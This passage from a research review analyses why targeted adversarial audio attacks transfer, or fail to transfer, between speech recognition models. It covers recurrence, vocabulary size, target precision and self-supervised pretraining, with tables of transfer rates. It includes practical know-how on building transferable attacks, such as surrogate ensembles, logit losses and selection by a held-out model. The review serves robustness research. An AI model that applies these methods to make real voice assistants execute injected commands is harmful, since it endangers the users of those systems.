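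ZQ-Attack, Fang and colleagues' method that starts from a spoken version of the command, succeeded with all ten commands on each of three Conformers with CTC and three Conformer transducers. The average SNR was 24 dB for the CTC models and 22 dB for the transducers, so the transducers needed perturbations about a fifth larger in amplitude. The surrogates included a small model from each family, so this was a test of transfer between related models. Even so, the transducers' prediction networks did not block the targeted attacks.

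### Low transfer without recurrence

Recurrence does not seem to be the main obstacle, because targeted attacks also transfer poorly between several recognisers without it. They failed between copies of the convolutional wav2letter, and Olivier and colleagues found little targeted transfer between transformers trained from scratch.

Fang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. None of the 16 open-source recognisers they attacked had a recurrent encoder, yet how loud the perturbation had to be varied widely. Jasper and QuartzNet, two convolutional recognisers, needed perturbations at about 13 dB, with roughly four times the amplitude that fooled the easiest Conformers. Fang and colleagues suspect that more accurate recognisers are easier to fool because they detect fainter features of the command.

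Untargeted attacks can also fail to transfer between models without recurrence. *Hearing the Unspoken* tested perturbations made on wav2vec 2.0 and on HuBERT, another model pretrained on unlabelled speech. The attacks raised WER from 2% to as much as 19% when transferred between these two, but were ineffective against the small version of Whisper. The paper suggests three reasons: Whisper's decoder can use context to correct damaged sounds, its supervised training may favour more robust features, and it has a different front end. None of these reasons involves recurrence, since all three models are transformers.

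The difficulty of transfer also depends on the attack. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters the features that a pretrained speech model extracts, then rebuilds the audio with a vocoder, a network that generates sound from such features. Its untargeted examples, made on the small Whisper model, transferred to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT.

Transfer can therefore be low without recurrence, though recurrence may lower it further where other obstacles are weak, as in the nine-word recogniser. The full-size comparisons cannot rule that out, because none of them changes only the recurrent part.

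State-space models could provide a cleaner test. They have a hidden state too, but in the basic form its update is linear:

> h_t = A · h_{t−1} + B · x_t

Without the tanh, an earlier frame's influence depends only on how long ago it occurred. The layer is then equivalent to one long convolution over the past, and a researcher could shorten that convolution to vary how far back the model remembers without changing the rest of the design. If accumulated differences in memory hinder transfer, the transfer rate should rise as the memory gets shorter. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (2024) studies the robustness of state-space models in general, but nobody appears to have published a transfer experiment on state-space speech recognisers.

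## Do larger vocabularies and longer outputs make transfer harder?

The ablation's other three experiments changed what the digit recogniser outputs. Transfer rose from 42% to 99% when the recogniser gave a single label to the whole recording. It fell to 19% when the recogniser had more words to choose from and to 4% when it output longer sequences. "Output size" is an imprecise name for the common cause because it can refer to three different quantities.

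| Quantity | In the ablation | In full-size recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| Output units (choices at each step) | Characters throughout, except in the single-label version | 29 symbols in DeepSpeech, 5,000 word pieces in some SpeechBrain models, over 50,000 in Whisper |
| Lexicon size (different words in the training data) | 9 or 30 | About 900,000 for LibriSpeech, by the ablation's count |
| Output length | 1 or 4 words | About 15 words in an average English sentence |

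Abdullah and colleagues varied the number of words in the vocabulary and the length of the output. A recogniser that spells out words needs few extra symbols to cover a larger vocabulary, since the names of the digits one to nine already use 14 of the 26 letters. The experiments therefore don't test whether a model with 50,000 word pieces is harder to fool than one with 29 symbols.

### One label for the whole recording

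For the single-label version, Abdullah and colleagues changed the final layer so that the network picks one of the nine digits for the entire recording instead of a character for every frame. Almost every attack then transferred.

They had expected a rise because a victim that spells out words has many chances to get a letter wrong. If it labels a few frames differently from the surrogate, "hat" can become "cat". Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. Digit names average four letters, and a victim that got each letter right 80% of the time, independently, would spell a four-letter word correctly 41% of the time.

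Lexicon size cannot explain the jump, because both versions learned the same nine words. But the spelling version can also output non-words such as "sevn", which presumably counted as failures. The ablation results don't show how many failures were near misses of this kind. They also don't include the single-label models' accuracy or their agreement with each other, so greater similarity between the copies could account for some of the rise.

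Abdullah and colleagues cite speaker recognition as support for the idea that larger outputs make transfer harder. It uses a similar pipeline but outputs a single speaker label instead of text, and targeted attacks on it have transferred. They suggest protecting speaker recognition by having a speech recogniser check the spoken words first. However, targeted attacks mostly failed to transfer in the *QFA2SR* experiments on speaker recognition, so a single-label output does not guarantee transfer.

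### Thirty words instead of nine

Abdullah and colleagues trained on all 30 words in Speech Commands for the vocabulary experiment. Transfer fell from 42% to 19%, and agreement between the copies fell from 92% to 87%. They accept that lower agreement caused part of the drop in transfer but think a five-point fall is too small to explain most of it.

Luck probably explains another part of the gap. An attack that pushes the victim to a random wrong word will hit the target one time in eight with nine words, but only one time in 29 with 30 words. Even if every attack that did not really transfer produced a random wrong word, which is a generous allowance for luck, the real transfer rates would be 34% and 16%, leaving 18 points of the 23-point gap.

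The 21 extra words also changed which sounds the models had to tell apart. Training five more copies on a different set of nine words would have shown how much the choice of words matters. For images, the choice of target class matters a good deal. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports a targeted attack on seven classifiers with the same 100 classes. On average, the attack succeeded 94% of the time when the target was "bicycle" and about 40% when it was "road".

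### Four words in a row

To lengthen the output, Abdullah and colleagues joined four recordings and their labels, which gave sequences such as "one nine one nine". Only 4% of attacks transferred. This looks like a large gain in robustness, but an attack now succeeded only if the victim got all four words right. If each word transferred independently at the control's rate, the expected result would be

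> 0.42⁴ = 0.031

or 3.1%. The observed rate is slightly higher and corresponds to about 45% per word. Given the margin of about ±5 points around the control's 42%, anything from 2% to 5% would fit.

On this reading, a word in a sequence transfers about as easily as a word on its own, and the drop comes from demanding four successes at once. Most of the "failed" attacks would have partly worked:

| Target words the victim gets right | Expected share of attacks |
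|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| One | 33% |
| Two | 36% |
| Three | 17% |
| All four | 3% |

The close match doesn't prove that the words are independent. Some recordings are probably easier to attack than others, so attacks on the words in one sequence would tend to succeed or fail together. That would raise the joint rate above 3.1% even if each word still transferred 42% of the time. A result of 4% could then mean that each word transferred less often than that, and that longer outputs add some robustness.

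Counting how many of the target words each victim model output would help separate the two explanations. A per-word rate near 42% would suggest that transfer is harder because every word must match, while a clearly lower rate would suggest added robustness. A cleaner test would be to change only one of the four words. If that attack transferred less often than in the one-word recogniser, the longer sequence itself would be protecting the victim model.

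An attacker who needs the whole command fails whether the obstacle is the exact-match requirement or added robustness. But the exact-match requirement is less of an obstacle if the victim tolerates small errors, as a voice assistant might when it transcribes "open the door" as "open door". Any added robustness would still make transfer harder.

### Partial credit at full size

Exact matching cannot explain the results for full-size recognisers. If each word transferred 42% of the time, the three-word target "open the door" would have transferred between the DeepSpeech models about 7% of the time, but it never did.

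Studies that give credit for each correct word also find little transfer. If 42% of the target words transferred, the WER against the target would be about 58%. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* reports WERs of 86% to 108% for models without self-supervised pretraining. *DistriBlock* tested two attacks, Carlini-Wagner and one that uses a model of human hearing to hide the perturbation, with 100 examples from each per pair of models, and found WERs much closer to 100% than to zero. Even single words hardly transfer between these recognisers, so something besides strict scoring must be responsible.

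Long targets can also be hard to produce on the surrogate itself. Lu and colleagues tried several targets on the attention-based model with their four-second universal sounds, which are played before the speech.

| Target | Words | Success on clean test recordings |
|---|---|---|
| "thank you" | 2 | 99.9% |
| "carpe diem" | 2 | 95.7% |
| "to be or not to be" | 6 | 66.9% |
| "to be or not to be that is the question" | 10 | 1.6% |
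| A sentence about Sisyphus | 26 | 0% |

This decline does not match what we would expect if each word succeeded independently, since 67% for six words would then imply about 51% for ten. The fixed length of the sound may be part of the reason. Lu and colleagues noticed that the sounds resembled the target phonetically, and a person cannot say 26 words in four seconds. Rare words were also harder. "Carpe diem" is as short as "thank you" but needed a sound with four times the peak amplitude.

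This difficulty did not lower the ablation's transfer rates, because they counted only attacks that succeeded on the surrogate, but it would stop a real attacker.

### How precisely the attack fixes the output

Olivier and colleagues propose more generally that an attack transfers less the more precisely it fixes the output. A targeted attack on CIFAR-10 chooses one of ten labels, while a five-word target from an English vocabulary of 170,000 words is one of about 10²⁶ sequences. They argue that a more precise goal depends on more of the features that the surrogate has learned, so the victim has to share more of those features for the attack to transfer.

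Targeted attacks are harder to transfer partly by definition, since every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one. Nafez and colleagues point out that a strong enough guarantee against untargeted attacks would therefore also rule out targeted ones. It takes evidence, however, to show that each part of a precise goal transfers less well than it would alone.

Olivier and colleagues tested the idea on images first. They made adversarial examples on ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier, and tried them on the larger ResNet-50. The attack had to fix the k most likely labels in order. With k = 3, for example, the model might have to rank an airplane as a car first, a bird second and a frog third. They drew random labels and probabilities for each of 256 images and ran the attack for 1,000 steps per label. An appendix gives the score as the share of ranks that match:

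> score = (1/k) · (number of the top k ranks at which the model's label is the target label)

A victim model that gets two of three ranks right scores 67%, and random guessing scores 10% for any number of labels k. With one label, the victim scored above 30%. As k increased, its score fell close to 10%, while the surrogate's stayed above 95%.

This scoring avoids the multiplication that may explain the four-word result. If every rank transferred 30% of the time, the score would stay at 30% no matter how many ranks the attack had to fix. The fall in the score is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis than the ablation's 4%.

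The evidence is still inconclusive, because lower ranks may be harder to transfer regardless of how many labels an attack targets. If the top label still transferred 30% of the time and every other rank matched only by chance, the score would be 14% for five labels and 12% for ten. In that case, targeting more labels would not have made the top label harder to transfer.

The attack's target confidence also changed, from 100% with one label to an average of 46% for the most probable label when five probabilities are chosen at random. In the earlier survey by Abdullah and colleagues, examples with low confidence transferred much less often. Olivier and colleagues could have separated these effects by fixing the top label's probability and reporting how often that label alone transferred.

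Attacks on image search show a similar contrast. The attack in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) only had to move an item up or down the results, and it transferred between different network designs. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, tried to put several items in an exact order. Their attack did not transfer, even between copies of a network that started from different random weights.

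### One extra word

For speech, Olivier and colleagues instead made the goal less precise in their experiment with the word "But" and five small Conformers trained on LibriSpeech. At an SNR of 30 dB, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on the surrogate and 11% to 28% of the time on the other models, averaging 18%. They contrast this with the 0% that Abdullah and colleagues found for arbitrary phrases on DeepSpeech.

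The two figures come from different recognisers, attacks and scoring rules, as well as targets of different precision. For one figure, any transcription that began with "But" counted as a success. A full-sentence attack on the same five Conformers would have been a better control.

"But" is also an easy word to add. Seven of the first 100 test sentences began with it, so a model trained on LibriSpeech is probably biased towards producing it there. The attack may have transferred because the target was close to the original transcription, as in the 2021 test with nearby transcriptions, rather than because it specified only one word. An attack targeting a rare first word would also specify only one word, so it could distinguish between the two explanations.

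Image research suggests that the target's closeness to the original output affects transfer by itself. *On Success and Simplicity* varied how likely the model considered the target label for the original image. With the usual loss, 90% of attacks transferred when the target was the second most likely label, but only 25% did when it was the least likely of 1,000. Every attack aimed for one specific label, so the targets were equally precise.

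### A thousand labels

Early results on images fit the idea that more labels make transfer harder. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, Liu and colleagues found that targeted attacks made with a single surrogate model almost never transferred. Even when they counted any attack that put the target label in the victim model's top five predictions, the highest success rate was 10%.

Later attacks transferred much better with the same 1,000 labels. The table gives targeted transfer rates from *On Success and Simplicity* after 20 and 300 steps, with two losses.

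| Surrogate and victim | Usual loss, 20 steps | Usual loss, 300 steps | Logit loss, 20 steps | Logit loss, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 27% | 43% | 29% | 73% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17% | 30% | 24% | 63% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 2% | 4% | 3% | 9% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 11% |
| Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 | 1% | 2% | 1% | 3% |

Liu and colleagues had also attacked VGG-16 with examples made on ResNet-50, and 1% of the examples transferred. The later attack reached 63% with smaller perturbations, although it used different images and target labels.

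Extra steps alone cannot explain the improvement, because Liu and colleagues had already run their attack for 100 steps, by which point its loss had converged. The later attack also resized and padded the image at random during optimisation, which discouraged it from relying on details that only the surrogate would notice. And it used a better loss. Let z be the network's raw score for the target label (the logit) and p the probability it assigns to that label. Then the two losses and their gradients with respect to z are

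> usual loss: −log p, with gradient −(1 − p)
>
> logit loss: −z, with gradient −1

When the surrogate gives the target a probability of 99%, the first gradient shrinks to 0.01 and the attack almost stops. The second gradient stays the same size, so the attack keeps strengthening the evidence for the target. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, 72% for the first pair in the table.

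The CTC loss also flattens as the target phrase approaches certainty, so attacks on speech recognisers may stop improving too early. However, the low rates for some image models show that a better loss does not always help much.

Transfer also depends on the surrogate model. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) found that targeted attacks transferred best from surrogates trained to be slightly robust to perturbations, and less well from more robust ones. In *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2021), a single network generates perturbations for many target labels, and its attacks succeed less often when it has to cover too many labels. The paper attributes this to the generator's limited capacity. In that case, adding labels makes the generator less effective without making the victim model more robust.

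Targeted transfer remains harder than untargeted transfer even with the improved attack. In *On Success and Simplicity*, 18% of the examples made Google's commercial image service return the target label, and 51% made it drop the correct label. The scoring was lenient because the service returns up to ten labels and a label with a similar meaning counted as a match.

Having a thousand labels therefore does not keep transfer rates near zero, and the early rates were low mostly because of the attacks used at the time. Something similar may be true of speech. Fang and colleagues' ZQ-Attack made commercial recognisers output whole commands with no wrong words, so a large vocabulary and a target of several words do not make transfer impossible. But voice commands are short, so this result is weak evidence about transfer when the target is a 15-word sentence.

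Some attacks avoid the problem by having no target text. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) lists reliance on specific output targets as one of the things that limit transfer, and its own attack instead disturbs the representation of meaning that speech systems extract from the audio.

### Characters or word pieces

No published experiment appears to change only the number of output units, and the result would be hard to predict. A victim model that outputs word pieces instead of characters has fewer chances to depart from the target phrase, but many more alternatives each time. "Open the door" takes 13 characters, counting the spaces, but perhaps only three word pieces. To get the whole phrase right 42% of the time, a model would need to get each character right about 94% of the time, or each word piece right about 75% of the time.

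The closest comparison is in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*. Its wav2vec 2.0 models have an output vocabulary of 31 characters, while its LSTM and transformer models have one of 5,000 word pieces. Targeted attacks transferred partially between the character models and hardly at all between the word-piece models. However, only the character models had self-supervised pretraining, which could also explain the difference.

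Olivier and colleagues later trained two wav2vec 2.0 models without pretraining, but still with character outputs. Targeted attacks between them had character-level success rates of 19% and 23%, barely above the roughly 15% to 20% that two unrelated sentences would score. The word-level success rate was zero. Character outputs are evidently not enough to make attacks transfer.

An attacker may also have a surrogate that uses different output units from the victim. The evidence from images is mixed on whether such a mismatch prevents transfer:

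- Liu and colleagues sent examples to Clarifai, a commercial service with its own set of labels. It gave a label close to the target for 18% of the examples made on several surrogates together, and for 2% of those made on one.
- *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021) attacked classifiers that had no labels in common with the surrogate, using a related label as a stand-in, such as "lizard" for "snake". Some of these attacks transferred.
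- *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) studied networks that detect edited images. When the victim differed from the surrogate only in how it defined its classes, a standard targeted attack never transferred.

Characters and word pieces are two ways of writing the same words, so a mismatch between them is probably less serious than a change in what the classes mean. Researchers could test this directly with the five Conformers by training the same encoder with 31 characters and with 5,000 word pieces, then attacking both versions with the same phrases at the same SNR.

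Output size also doesn't explain why pretraining affects transfer. The pretrained wav2vec 2.0 models and those trained from scratch all output characters, and the attacks on both used whole sentences as targets. Yet roughly half the target words transferred between the two base models that share a pretrained encoder.

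## Why do attacks transfer between self-supervised models?

Targeted attacks transfer much better between recognisers that were pretrained on untranscribed audio before being trained to transcribe speech. An earlier comparison by Olivier and Raj gave the first hint of this. In 2022, Olivier and colleagues ran a larger experiment and an ablation, and concluded that self-supervised pretraining was the cause.

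### What the models predict

In self-supervised pretraining, a model receives a recording with some parts hidden and predicts something about those parts. The answers come from the recording itself, so nobody has to write transcripts. The three best-known methods for speech use nearly the same network, convolutions followed by a transformer, and differ mainly in what the network predicts.

wav2vec 2.0 hides about half of the vectors that come out of its convolutions, in stretches of 0.3 seconds on average. At each hidden position, the transformer has to pick the correct sound unit from a list that also contains 100 wrong ones, which come from other hidden positions in the same recording. The units belong to an inventory of up to 102,400 that the model learns at the same time. Baevski and colleagues train it with this loss:

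> loss = −log( exp(sim(c, q) / κ) / Σ over the 101 candidates q′ of exp(sim(c, q′) / κ) )

Here c is the transformer's output at the hidden position, q is the correct unit, sim is the cosine similarity and κ is a constant. The loss is small when the output is closer to the correct unit than to the other 100.

HuBERT predicts labels that are fixed before training starts. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) first sorted short frames of audio into 100 clusters by their MFCCs and trained a model to predict the cluster of each hidden frame. It then sorted that model's internal features into 500 clusters and trained a second model on these better labels. The two largest versions, Large and X-Large, learned from labels made with the second model.

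*data2vec* (Baevski, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) trains one copy of a network, the student, to reproduce the internal vectors of another copy, the teacher, and uses no inventory of units. The teacher receives the whole recording, so its vectors carry information from all of it, while the student receives the recording with parts hidden. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the two improve together (*AV-data2vec*, 2023).

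Researchers can turn a model pretrained with any of these methods into a speech recogniser by adding a small output layer and training the model on some transcribed speech. The recogniser outputs characters and uses CTC.

### 85 recordings and twelve victims

Olivier and colleagues chose 85 LibriSpeech recordings of three to seven seconds and assigned each one a target sentence of similar length from another part of the collection, such as "Now go I can't keep my eyes open". The attack minimised the combined loss of two surrogates, the Large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, both pretrained on 60,000 hours of Libri-Light audiobooks.

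The attack ran for 10,000 steps, long enough to overfit to the surrogates. To limit this, the researchers kept dropout on in the surrogates and, for each recording, chose the perturbation with the lowest loss on a third model, Data2Vec Base. They then tested the same 85 files on twelve other recognisers. The table gives word-level success rates at the main setting of 30 dB and with a louder perturbation at 22 dB.

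| Victim | Audio used for pretraining | Targeted, 30 dB | Targeted, 22 dB | Untargeted, 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT X-Large | Libri-Light | 80.9% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Data2Vec Large | LibriSpeech | 66.0% | 86.4% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 960 hours of transcripts | LibriSpeech | 55.7% | 62.9% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 100 hours of transcripts | LibriSpeech | 53.9% | 59.5% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | LibriSpeech | 50.7% | 49.4% | 100% |
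| UniSpeech-SAT Base | LibriSpeech | 50.4% | 62.4% | 100% |
| WavLM Base | Libri-Light and two other collections | 21.7% | 22.9% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 36.1% | 100% |
| M-CTC Large | None | 7.5% | 3.5% | 76.4% |
| Speech2Text | None | 7.3% | 2.3% | 63.3% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | None | 5.9% | 1.5% | 86.4% |
| SpeechBrain transformer | None | 6.5% | 1.2% | 90.6% |

Six victim models transcribed at least half of the target words at a noise level where targeted attacks had not transferred at all between DeepSpeech-style models. The highest figure, for HuBERT X-Large, is the least representative because that model learned from the same cluster labels and 60,000 hours of audio as HuBERT Large, one of the surrogates. Data2Vec Large is also closely related to the model used to select the examples. About 50% is a fairer estimate for a victim with less closely related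 pretraining.

Part of the success came from language models, which many recognisers use to choose between similar-sounding texts. Without one, the success rate fell to 64% on HuBERT X-Large and to between 40% and 57% on the next five victims. The targets were ordinary English sentences, so a language model that makes a garbled transcription more like ordinary English will often bring it closer to the target.

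The two rates near 20% suggest that the pretraining audio matters, but each has another possible explanation. WavLM's pretraining data did include Libri-Light, along with other audio, and its training also involved removing noise from speech, which could have made it harder to attack. The Common Voice model was less accurate than the others, with a WER of 7.7% on clean speech.

On the four models without self-supervision, the targeted success rates were 6% to 8%, and they fell when the perturbation became louder. A partly successful attack should improve with more noise, so most of these matches were probably coincidences, such as common words that appear in both sentences. The untargeted attack still did a lot of damage to these models. For example, it had a 91% success rate on the SpeechBrain transformer, which had a WER of 2.3% before the attack. Pretraining affected whether the victim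 output the chosen sentence far more than whether it made mistakes.

### The same architecture without pretraining

MFCC features, recurrent layers and output size could also explain these results. The pretrained victims have no MFCC stage or recurrent layers, and they output characters. The four resistant models have other designs, and the CRDNN has recurrent layers. Olivier and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect from the 2022 ablation somewhat more transfer between wav2vec 2.0 models than between DeepSpeech models, but not this much.

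To separate the two explanations, they trained the wav2vec 2.0 architecture from scratch on 960 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech, in both sizes. They compared these models with public ones that had gone through pretraining, using one surrogate at a time and 1,000 attack steps. The rates below are at character level, and dashes mark pairs that are the same model or share a pretrained encoder. (The caption of the original table says that its rows are the surrogates, but its headings and the discussion show that the columns are.)

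| Victim | Surrogate: Base, pretrained | Surrogate: Large, pretrained on LibriSpeech | Surrogate: Large, pretrained on Libri-Light | Surrogate: Base, from scratch | Surrogate: Large, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, pretrained | – | 47% | 45% | 3% | 3% |
| Base, pretrained, 10 hours of transcripts | – | 43% | 43% | 3% | 4% |
| Base, pretrained, 1 hour of transcripts | – | 41% | 37% | 3% | 3% |
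| Large, pretrained on LibriSpeech | 45% | – | 37% | 2% | 3% |
| Large, pretrained on Libri-Light | 29% | 25% | – | 3% | 2% |
| Base, from scratch | 8% | 11% | 7% | – | 19% |
| Large, from scratch | 8% | 11% | 8% | 23% | – |

Attacks made on one pretrained model fooled other pretrained models 25% to 47% of the time. The same attacks succeeded only 7% to 11% of the time against models trained from scratch, and about 4% when the surrogate was one of the two with little transcribed data. All the models had the same front end, network type and output units, so these can't explain the gap. Differences in training audio can't explain it either, at least for the pretrained Base model, which was trained on the same 960 hours as the models trained from scratch.

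Any two English sentences share some letters in the same order, so even unrelated sentences get a character-level score of 15% to 20%. The scores of 19% and 23% between the two models trained from scratch therefore show almost no transfer.

Many scores lie below this baseline, which can happen when the output and the target differ in length. An empty transcription scores zero, and so does one with many extra characters. If the examples made on models trained from scratch mostly did not affect the pretrained victims, then 2% to 4% may be a better baseline for this test than 15% to 20%. In that case, the 19% and 23% would be weak but real transfer, though still much less than between pretrained models.

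### Were the models from scratch just worse?

The models trained from scratch recognised speech poorly, with a WER of 9.1% for Large and 11.3% for Base, while Baevski and colleagues had reached 2.1% from scratch with a language model. Olivier and colleagues had no public recipe for training from scratch, so they adapted the fine-tuning settings. An effect of the gap in accuracy could therefore be mistaken for an effect of pretraining.

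As a control, the study included pretrained Base models fine-tuned on very little transcribed data. With ten hours of transcripts, the WER was 11.1%, almost the same as for the Base model trained from scratch. With one hour, it was 24.5%. Low accuracy did not protect these models, since attacks from the two Large surrogates scored 37% to 43% on them, compared with 7% to 11% on the more accurate model trained from scratch.

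The main experiment also points to pretraining. Three of the models that resisted the attacks had a WER of 2.3% to 3.5% on clean speech, about as good as the pretrained victims. These three differ from wav2vec 2.0 in design, and the models trained from scratch differ in accuracy, but only pretraining differs in both comparisons.

For surrogates the control gives a different answer. The next table uses the Base model throughout, and WER is without a language model.

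| Base surrogate | Surrogate's WER | Success on Large, pretrained on LibriSpeech | Success on Large, pretrained on Libri-Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 960 hours of transcripts | 3.4% | 45% | 29% |
| Pretrained, 100 hours | 6.2% | 20% | 11% |
| Pretrained, 10 hours | 11.1% | 13% | 6% |
| Pretrained, 1 hour | 24.5% | 8% | 3% |
| From scratch, 960 hours | 11.3% | 2% | 3% |

All four pretrained surrogates started from the same encoder, yet transfer fell steadily as the transcribed data shrank. The attack worked on each surrogate itself more than 96% of the time, so failure there doesn't explain the drop. At matched accuracy, the pretrained surrogate scored higher than the one trained from scratch, but both were below the level of two random sentences. Olivier and colleagues call pretraining "a necessary condition" in both the surrogate and the victim. Their evidence for the victim is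 good, but the results don't show whether an accurate surrogate trained from scratch would also transfer badly.

Their word-level results also depended heavily on the attack itself. With a single wav2vec 2.0 surrogate and 1,000 steps, separately pretrained wav2vec 2.0 victims transcribed only 0% to 12% of the target words. HuBERT Large was a much better surrogate, reaching 39% on wav2vec 2.0 Large and 55% on HuBERT X-Large. The rates above 50% on a range of victims came only with two surrogates, ten times as many steps and a third model to select the result. In the one example whose loss they plot, switching off dropout made the attack fit the surrogate faster but lose its effect on the victims.

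The 2022 abstract calls self-supervised learning "the main cause" of transfer. A later workshop version, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, more cautiously calls it "a major cause", which fits the results better.

### The feature-overlap hypothesis

Olivier and colleagues attribute the transfer to self-supervised models learning many of the same cues. Speech is so redundant that people can follow it after a filter has removed most of its frequencies, and a recogniser can likewise transcribe it from a fraction of the available cues. A model trained on transcripts can therefore succeed with any sufficient set of cues, so two such models can end up relying on different ones. Self-supervised models learn to predict hidden parts of the audio, a harder task that favours learning as many cues as possible. Two models that each learn nearly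 all the cues must have many in common.

An invented example shows why this would matter most for targeted attacks. Suppose that speech contains 100 cues and any 30 are enough for transcription. Two recognisers that each learn 30 at random have about 9 in common, so a cue the surrogate uses has a 30% chance of also working on the victim. If pretraining makes each model learn 90 of the 100, the chance is 90%. For an attack that needs one cue, that is a threefold improvement. For an attack that needs five cues at once, the chance rises from

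> 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2% to 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

A more specific target needs more cues, as Olivier and colleagues argued from their experiments on target precision. The numbers are arbitrary, but the pattern matches the main experiment, where pretraining raised untargeted success modestly and targeted success about tenfold.

Olivier and colleagues do not test the hypothesis in the paper. They write that verifying it "would pose important difficulties" and offer what they call a high-level justification.

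Some of their own results are hard to explain by overlap alone, because overlap is symmetrical and the transfer they measured is not. Examples made on HuBERT Large scored 69% on Data2Vec Large, but examples made on Data2Vec Large scored only 30% on HuBERT Large. Similarly, examples made on the best wav2vec 2.0 surrogate scored 57% on the Common Voice model, but examples made on the Common Voice model scored 12% or less on every other model. Overlap may set an upper limit on transfer, but something else must determine how much of the overlap an attack can use. One candidate is the smoothness of the surrogate's loss, which Demontis and colleagues found to matter for other classifiers.

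Pretraining on more audio seems to make a model a better surrogate. The wav2vec 2.0 Large model pretrained on 60,000 hours beat the one pretrained on 960 hours by 13 to 22 points on four of five victims. Two of those four were Data2Vec models pretrained only on LibriSpeech, so the advantage did not depend on the victim being pretrained on the larger collection.

### Have later studies found the overlap?

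Researchers have compared the internal representations of speech models for other reasons, testing whether two models arrange the same recordings similarly. *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chung, Belinkov and Glass, 2020) compared nine models trained on LibriSpeech with three self-supervised methods. Two models with the same training objective, even if one was recurrent and the other a transformer, were always more similar than two with different objectives. *Phone and speaker spatial organization in self-supervised speech representations* (2023) reached a similar conclusion.

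This finding supports the idea that what a model learns depends more on its training task than on its architecture. That idea fits less well with the transfer between wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Data2Vec, whose objectives differ. Chung and colleagues included no models trained only on transcripts, so their results can't show whether pretraining increases overlap.

The objectives of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT may be more similar than they look. *Learning Speech Representations with Variational Predictive Coding* (2026) derives the wav2vec 2.0 loss from a general framework and finds it analogous to predicting the label of a hidden frame, as HuBERT does. In *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) gave HuBERT the wav2vec 2.0 type of loss and kept everything else the same. The change had little effect on how strongly the model's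 layers correlated with phonemes, words and speakers. The number of relabelling rounds had a large effect. After the second round, the final layers held more information about phonemes and words and less about the speaker.

HuBERT Large, the best surrogate in the transfer experiments, is in effect a third-round model. Relabelling may be part of the reason it transfers best, though nobody appears to have checked. Huo and Dunbar have released models that share the same architecture and data and differ only in loss and round, so running the same attack on them would be a fairly easy test.

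All these studies describe how models represent clean speech. Two models can identify the same phonemes in a recording and still respond differently to a small perturbation. The cosine similarity between the models' gradients with respect to the audio is the relevant quantity for transfer. Comparing it for pairs of pretrained models and pairs trained from scratch would test the hypothesis more directly than comparing representations, but no published study seems to do this.

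*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* comes closest to explaining this transfer. Its attack combines several surrogates, including HuBERT, the Whisper encoder and a speech tokeniser, which turns audio into discrete units for a language model. For 30 recordings, the researchers extracted the single direction that the surrogates' gradients had most in common. A perturbation along that direction alone gave HuBERT a WER of 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack and 26% for the rest of the perturbation. In a separate test, random noise with the same energy produced a WER of only 10%, and the attack's perturbation shifted in time produced 14%. The damage therefore depends on the exact shape of the perturbation and on its timing relative to the speech.

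This is good evidence that different speech encoders share sensitive directions. It is weaker evidence about transfer, because HuBERT was one of the surrogates used to define the shared direction. The result also isn't specific to self-supervised models, since Whisper was trained on transcripts. The attack was untargeted, so one shared direction could be enough for it but not for making a model output a chosen sentence.

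By contrast, *SoundBreak* (2026) concludes that perturbations against the audio encoders of models that combine sound, images and text are highly specific to one encoder. A perturbation made on one encoder lowered the cosine similarity between its clean and perturbed representations to 0.50, while three other encoders kept similarities of 0.62 to 0.75. Some of the effect may still have transferred, but it is hard to say how much without a figure for random noise.

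### Partial replications

No other group appears to have repeated the comparison between pretrained models and models trained from scratch, but several groups have found untargeted transfer where the hypothesis predicts it. For example, Nafez and colleagues report it between public models and their fine-tuned copies, which share most of what they have learned.

*Hearing the Unspoken* used essentially the same Large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT as Olivier and colleagues. A network generated the perturbations, which covered three seconds of each recording at 20 dB. Averaged over twelve settings, examples made on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's WER from 2% to 11.3%, and examples made on HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's to 8.4%. A single perturbation made on wav2vec 2.0 for use on any recording was almost as effective on HuBERT, raising its WER to 8.5%, which suggests that part of the shared weakness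 depends little on the words spoken.

Wav2vec 2.0 was the better surrogate here. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that wav2vec 2.0's loss produces features that are easier to separate, while HuBERT's clusters lead to more idiosyncratic boundaries. In the targeted experiments HuBERT was the better surrogate, with 72% of characters transferring from HuBERT Large to wav2vec 2.0 Large and 49% the other way. The models were nearly identical in the two studies, so the difference must come from the attacks or the scoring, and the pretraining methods alone can't explain both results.

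### Using a pretrained model to guide the attack

If pretrained models contain cues that most recognisers use, an attacker could take those cues directly from a pretrained model. The 2025 attack by Jin and colleagues does this by guiding the perturbation towards features that speech representation models have learned.

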